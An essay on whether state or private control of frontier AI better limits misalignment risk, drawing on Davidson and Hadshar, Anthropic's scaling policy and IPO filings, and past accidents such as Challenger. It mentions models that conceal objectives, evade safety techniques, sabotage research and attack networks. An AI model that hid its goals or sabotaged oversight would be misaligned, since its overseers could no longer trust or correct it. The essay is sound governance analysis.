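The American arrangement in 2026 is less reassuring than Barnett and Scher's middling rating for lightly regulated companies might suggest. The US government has publicly said that it intends to win the race, which removes much of the reassurance that private ownership could offer. Yet it has not taken the control over companies that would help it keep a promise to slow down, or learn within the hour that an American company's AI agents had broken into a Chinese network.

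## How government or company control changes the risk of misalignment

A government that took over AI development would probably employ many of the same researchers and train models in the same way, so its models would start out with much the same faults. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high under both government and company control. But whoever is in charge decides how fast the researchers have to work and whether they stop when a test goes badly.

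### Merging the projects

The fullest comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They compare one project with several, which is not quite the same as comparing state with private ownership. They explain in the notes to the forum version that the United States could get to one project by merging all the projects or by shutting down all but the leader. Either way, the government would have to be heavily involved.

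A single project would have no American competitors, which should reduce the pressure to skimp on safety. Davidson and Hadshar think this effect may be smaller than it looks, because teams within the project could still compete and the government could instead restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research so that they look more responsible than their rivals.

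Merging the American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling chips might lengthen it, which would leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the American one. A single large project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several small ones. Even if the lead grew, the project's leaders might find it politically harder to use the extra time for safety, because they would have justified the merger by the need to beat China.

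Security matters for misalignment because a thief may run a stolen model with fewer precautions than its makers would. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could call on the government's security experts, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. Davidson and Hadshar expect a merger to make models harder to steal but also more tempting, so they think it would do more to keep models from terrorists than from China.

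They conclude that the overall effect is very unclear, but lean towards thinking a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would give a few people rather than because of misalignment. They put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 percent and doubt that a merger would reduce it much. Someone who thinks the chance is 40 percent would care more about even a modest reduction.

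Their view also depends on the alternative to a single project being tolerable. In 2024 they thought the government could feasibly regulate the race between American companies, although they said they could be wrong about this. By the end of 2026, the government had settled for voluntary promises. If this continues, the realistic alternative to one project is a barely regulated race, so the case for merging is stronger than the one they considered.

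### Dangerous draws and slow projects

One reader replied that building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems, so more projects mean more draws. This differs from the unilateralist's curse because nobody has to misjudge the danger. If five developers all correctly see a small risk and decide to take it, the risk is still taken five times. The argument assumes that destruction is easier than protection, so that a safe system built three months before a dangerous one would be little help.

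The opposing view is that one good developer could make the others safe. It might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces models that scheme. Other companies and regulators would find that evidence hard to ignore.

Which of these views is right matters a great deal. Suppose there are five projects, and each has an 80 percent chance of building a safe system, independently of the others. If one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, all five projects must succeed, and the chance of that is 33 percent. If one safe system is enough to prevent a catastrophe, only one project must succeed, and the chance of that is over 99.9 percent. Merging them into a single project with the same 80 percent chance would therefore be much safer in the first case and much more dangerous in the second. In reality, the five projects would often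 fail together because they use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so the 33 and 99.9 percent figures would both move closer to 80 percent.

So far, one company's failure has helped warn the others. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage and led OpenAI's competitors to promise more caution. But companies can learn from failures this way only while misaligned systems are too weak to do irreparable harm, so the argument for fewer projects gets stronger as AI improves.

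Another reader thought a merger would probably slow progress a great deal, and that this was the most important effect the essay had missed. The reader gave the example of nuclear fusion. Many groups worked on it in the 1960s and learned quickly, but progress became very slow after governments concentrated their money on one type of reactor. Someone else answered that fusion couldn't advance without better magnets and materials, in which case funding may have become concentrated because progress was slow. The Manhattan Project is a poor counterexample to the claim that merging slows progress, because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it.

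Davidson and Hadshar had mentioned bureaucracy only as something that might shorten the lead over China. The reply treats it as a benefit, because it would give researchers more time for alignment. Davidson called this position reasonable but did not favour an untargeted slowdown that also made people less competent, since reducing the risk will take competent work. The benefit also depends on the rival being slow. If a merger halved the American pace, a three-month lead would be gone in six months, and the project's leaders would then have more reason to rush.

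### The power to stop

A merged project could be more cautious than separate companies. If three companies with 30 units of computing power each merged, they could give a third of the total to safety research and still have 60 units for making models more capable, twice as much as any of them had before. But officials who wanted above all to beat China could use all 90 units to go faster.

A government could also stop a merged project with a single order, whereas a company would have to decide to stop its own work. Anthropic has given more thought than most to how it would do so. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its mission, has the right to elect a majority of the board. An outside investor must have held at least 10 percent of a certain class of votes for a year to enforce the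 trust's terms in court. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews the prospectus for the company's public share sale in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Founders who took a danger seriously could therefore stop work against investors' wishes, but the founders could also continue work against the wishes of the trust.

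Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who administers the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough to go ahead. They at least know the technology, whereas a president could put a national project under someone who knew little about AI or cared little about its dangers. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay expected Trump to do that. It is harder to stop everyone when there are five companies with five chief executives, but one person's complacency is also less likely to set the policy for the whole country.

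The American government can already interrupt a company's business, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted access to two Anthropic models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on that order, distinguishes between withdrawing a finished model and stopping a company from building the next one. The power to stop development matters more for misalignment, because a model with hidden goals could sabotage research inside the company long before any customer used it.

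### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Private companies keep many secrets, but outsiders can test the models they sell, and their employees talk to reporters. Some outsiders now see much more. METR's staff, for example, saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted from their published assessment and could give their own opinion of what it showed.

Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At least 200 employees must receive the full version. If a report covers models that can automate AI research, and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see the full report, except for anything the company must legally withhold. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything that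 isn't confidential, including criticism of the company. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

These are Anthropic's own rules, and it can change them. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The latest entitles fewer people to the full reports, which previously went to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. A company whose secrets become about as important as a state programme's will tend to restrict what its staff can see, as a state programme does.

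A military project would start with much stricter secrecy than a company. An employee who gave a newspaper classified evidence of misalignment could go to prison. Outside evaluators would need clearances from the government whose project they were judging. Scientists elsewhere could not learn from the project's mistakes, which is especially serious for misalignment because Americans would be safer if Chinese developers also knew which training methods produce models that hide their goals. A government could publish the warning without the methods, but others would find it hard to check.

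A government can control AI development and still disclose safety problems. The British government's AI Security Institute published an account of its own AI agents attacking real people. Congress can hold hearings, and many agencies have inspectors who investigate complaints. A civilian laboratory required by law to publish its safety results could be more open than a private company. But the proposals for a decisive lead favor secrecy, since part of their aim is to keep American methods from China.

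### Investors and generals

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Amodei said at the opening ceremony that the company had been obsessed with safety from the start.

A listed company has to explain a missed revenue target to thousands of shareholders. Sharma describes a safety team that wants to delay a launch when the company has already promised delivery to customers and reserved the computing power. He argues that a company that cannot afford to stop has in effect already decided to go ahead, so he suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs before each launch what a 90-day delay would cost.

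Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's very high offer just because they thought he would run the site badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse money. They also have wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit, so the status protects a board that chooses to be cautious but does not require caution. Sarah Kreps says in the same article that the real test will come when public benefit is costly.

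Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, the core of its business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, although it will allow outside evaluators in. A company that has told investors its plan depends on recursive self-improvement would have trouble giving up this research, the riskiest kind, while its competitors continued.

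Shareholders have little financial reason to worry about the worst outcomes, because they can lose only what they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic accident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

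But the listing also forced the company to disclose more and to describe its risks with some care, because a company that misleads investors can be sued. Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. A secret government project would not have to admit this publicly. Going public can also make a company less dependent on its largest backers. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that Anthropic would rely less on Google and Amazon.

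Generals would press a state project for weapons and cyber tools better than the enemy's, and in a crisis they would want them at once. A company can refuse such a customer. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump told all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its models. The company went to court and largely won in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in September. The head of a government laboratory who refused a similar order could resign, but the government would keep the models.

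Governments can also punish caution in private companies. Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). That risk gives shareholders a commercial reason to want a company that says less about danger.

### What past accidents show

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is evidence against the argument, sometimes made by people who favour state control, that governments are more careful because they don't have to make a profit. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, challenged the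 advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

NASA was under pressure from an ambitious flight schedule, and its managers were far too confident in the shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights.

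A warning about a new AI model could be lost in the same way, because test results would also have to pass through several layers of managers who had promised a launch. Recovery might be harder than it was for NASA. NASA had photographs and wreckage, a public inquiry found the cause, and the shuttles stayed on the ground for 32 months. A misaligned AI might hide the evidence, or do so much damage the first time that nobody could try again.

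Secrecy made the safety record of nuclear weapons harder to judge. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In January 1961, a bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The public did not see his report until 2013. In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, warned that older bombs lacked modern safety devices. The armed forces were slow to replace them, partly because they worried more about a bomb failing to go off in a war than about an accident. Some of the older weapons stayed in service until about 1990.

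That preference for a weapon that works over one that is safe is a good reason to worry about a military AI project. The lucky outcomes with bombs are a poor reason for confidence, because a misaligned AI, unlike a bomb, might look for a way around its safeguards.

States can do much better. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, an engineer, led the programme for more than thirty years, chose its officers himself and was responsible for safety as well as performance. But scientists understood the physics of his reactors, and he had decades to build good habits. An AI project would not have that scientific understanding of its systems, and a race would not leave it the time to build such habits.

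Companies are not always careful, even though an accident could ruin them. Boeing launched the 737 Max in 2011, in a hurry to compete with a more efficient aircraft from Airbus. It added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. It told airlines that pilots would not need simulator training, and it left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a faulty sensor could cause trouble. In October 2018, a faulty sensor led to a crash that killed 189 people. Boeing kept the aircraft in service while it worked on a repair, and a second crash killed 157 people less than five months later. American regulators, who had let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification, grounded the aircraft only after most other countries had.

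Fear of ruin did not make Boeing careful enough, even though crashes cannot be hidden and customers care about safety above all. The same fear would give an AI company less reason to look for faults that its customers cannot see. Private airlines do fly millions of people safely every day in aircraft from Boeing and Airbus, but regulators can ground a dangerous type of aircraft, and investigators publish the cause of each crash. The American companies that build the most advanced AI have no regulator with the same powers, so we can infer little about how they will behave from aviation's everyday safety record.

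We can't tell from these cases whether states or companies have more accidents, because people remember the cases for having gone wrong. In three of them, engineers saw the problem before the people in charge acted on it, and in two of those, the action came after a disaster.

### A warning when a rival is close

Suppose researchers at a company three months ahead of its nearest rival test their newest model for hidden goals, and the result is positive. The test catches 80 percent of models that hide their goals, but it also flags 10 percent of those that don't. If the researchers had thought there was a 5 percent chance of hidden goals, they should now put it at about 30 percent. That is alarming, but a manager who wants to carry on can truthfully say that the model probably has no hidden goals. The evidence may also be unreliable if AI models helped produce it. Anthropic told investors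 that its models do more and more of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work.

| | A company with Anthropic's rules | A classified government project |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The researchers, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, then the board, the trust, at least 200 employees and perhaps an outside reviewer | The researchers, the project's director and officials with clearance, perhaps including a few members of Congress |
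| Who can stop | The chief executive and the officer, or the board above them | The director, unless the president disagrees |
| What stopping costs | Sales, the share price and the lead | The lead, and the careers of officials who promised to win |

Anthropic's rules leave room for delay in telling the public. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model already in use internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has written about before. Executives who thought the test had given a false alarm might never make that decision, so the 30 days would never begin. Their employees could report them anonymously, and one recipient of such reports must be an executive outside the officer's chain of command.

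Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, and it ends when the company no longer thinks it has a significant lead. With a rival three months behind, Anthropic could go ahead without breaking the promise, though it says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. If its main argument for going ahead was that the rival would soon have an equally dangerous model, the board and the trust would both have to approve.

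Anthropic could afford to pause for a while. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. If a three-month pause prevented another 45 percent rise, the company would lose about $7.6 billion in revenue. Its shareholders could lose much more. Anthropic was worth roughly $1 trillion before the listing, and a 10 percent fall from that value would cost them $100 billion. A longer pause would be harder to afford, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power.

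A government project would face no pressure from shareholders, but whether it could stop more easily than a company depends mostly on who the rival is. If the rival is another American company, a merger brings it into the same project, and the director can spend three months investigating a fault without falling behind anyone at home. If a separate company paused for that long, its rival would catch up, perhaps with a model that had the same fault and had never been tested for it. If the rival is Chinese, a pause sets the project back by the same three months as it would a company. The project may then find it harder to stop than a company would, because it was created to beat China and fewer people outside it would know about the problem and be able to object.

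Davidson and Hadshar suggest an arrangement that would help in the first case. Companies would stay separate, but they would need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable AI. A company with a positive test could report the result to that body, which could then withhold approval from every American developer until each had run the same test. The United States would still need an agreement with Beijing to stop a Chinese developer.
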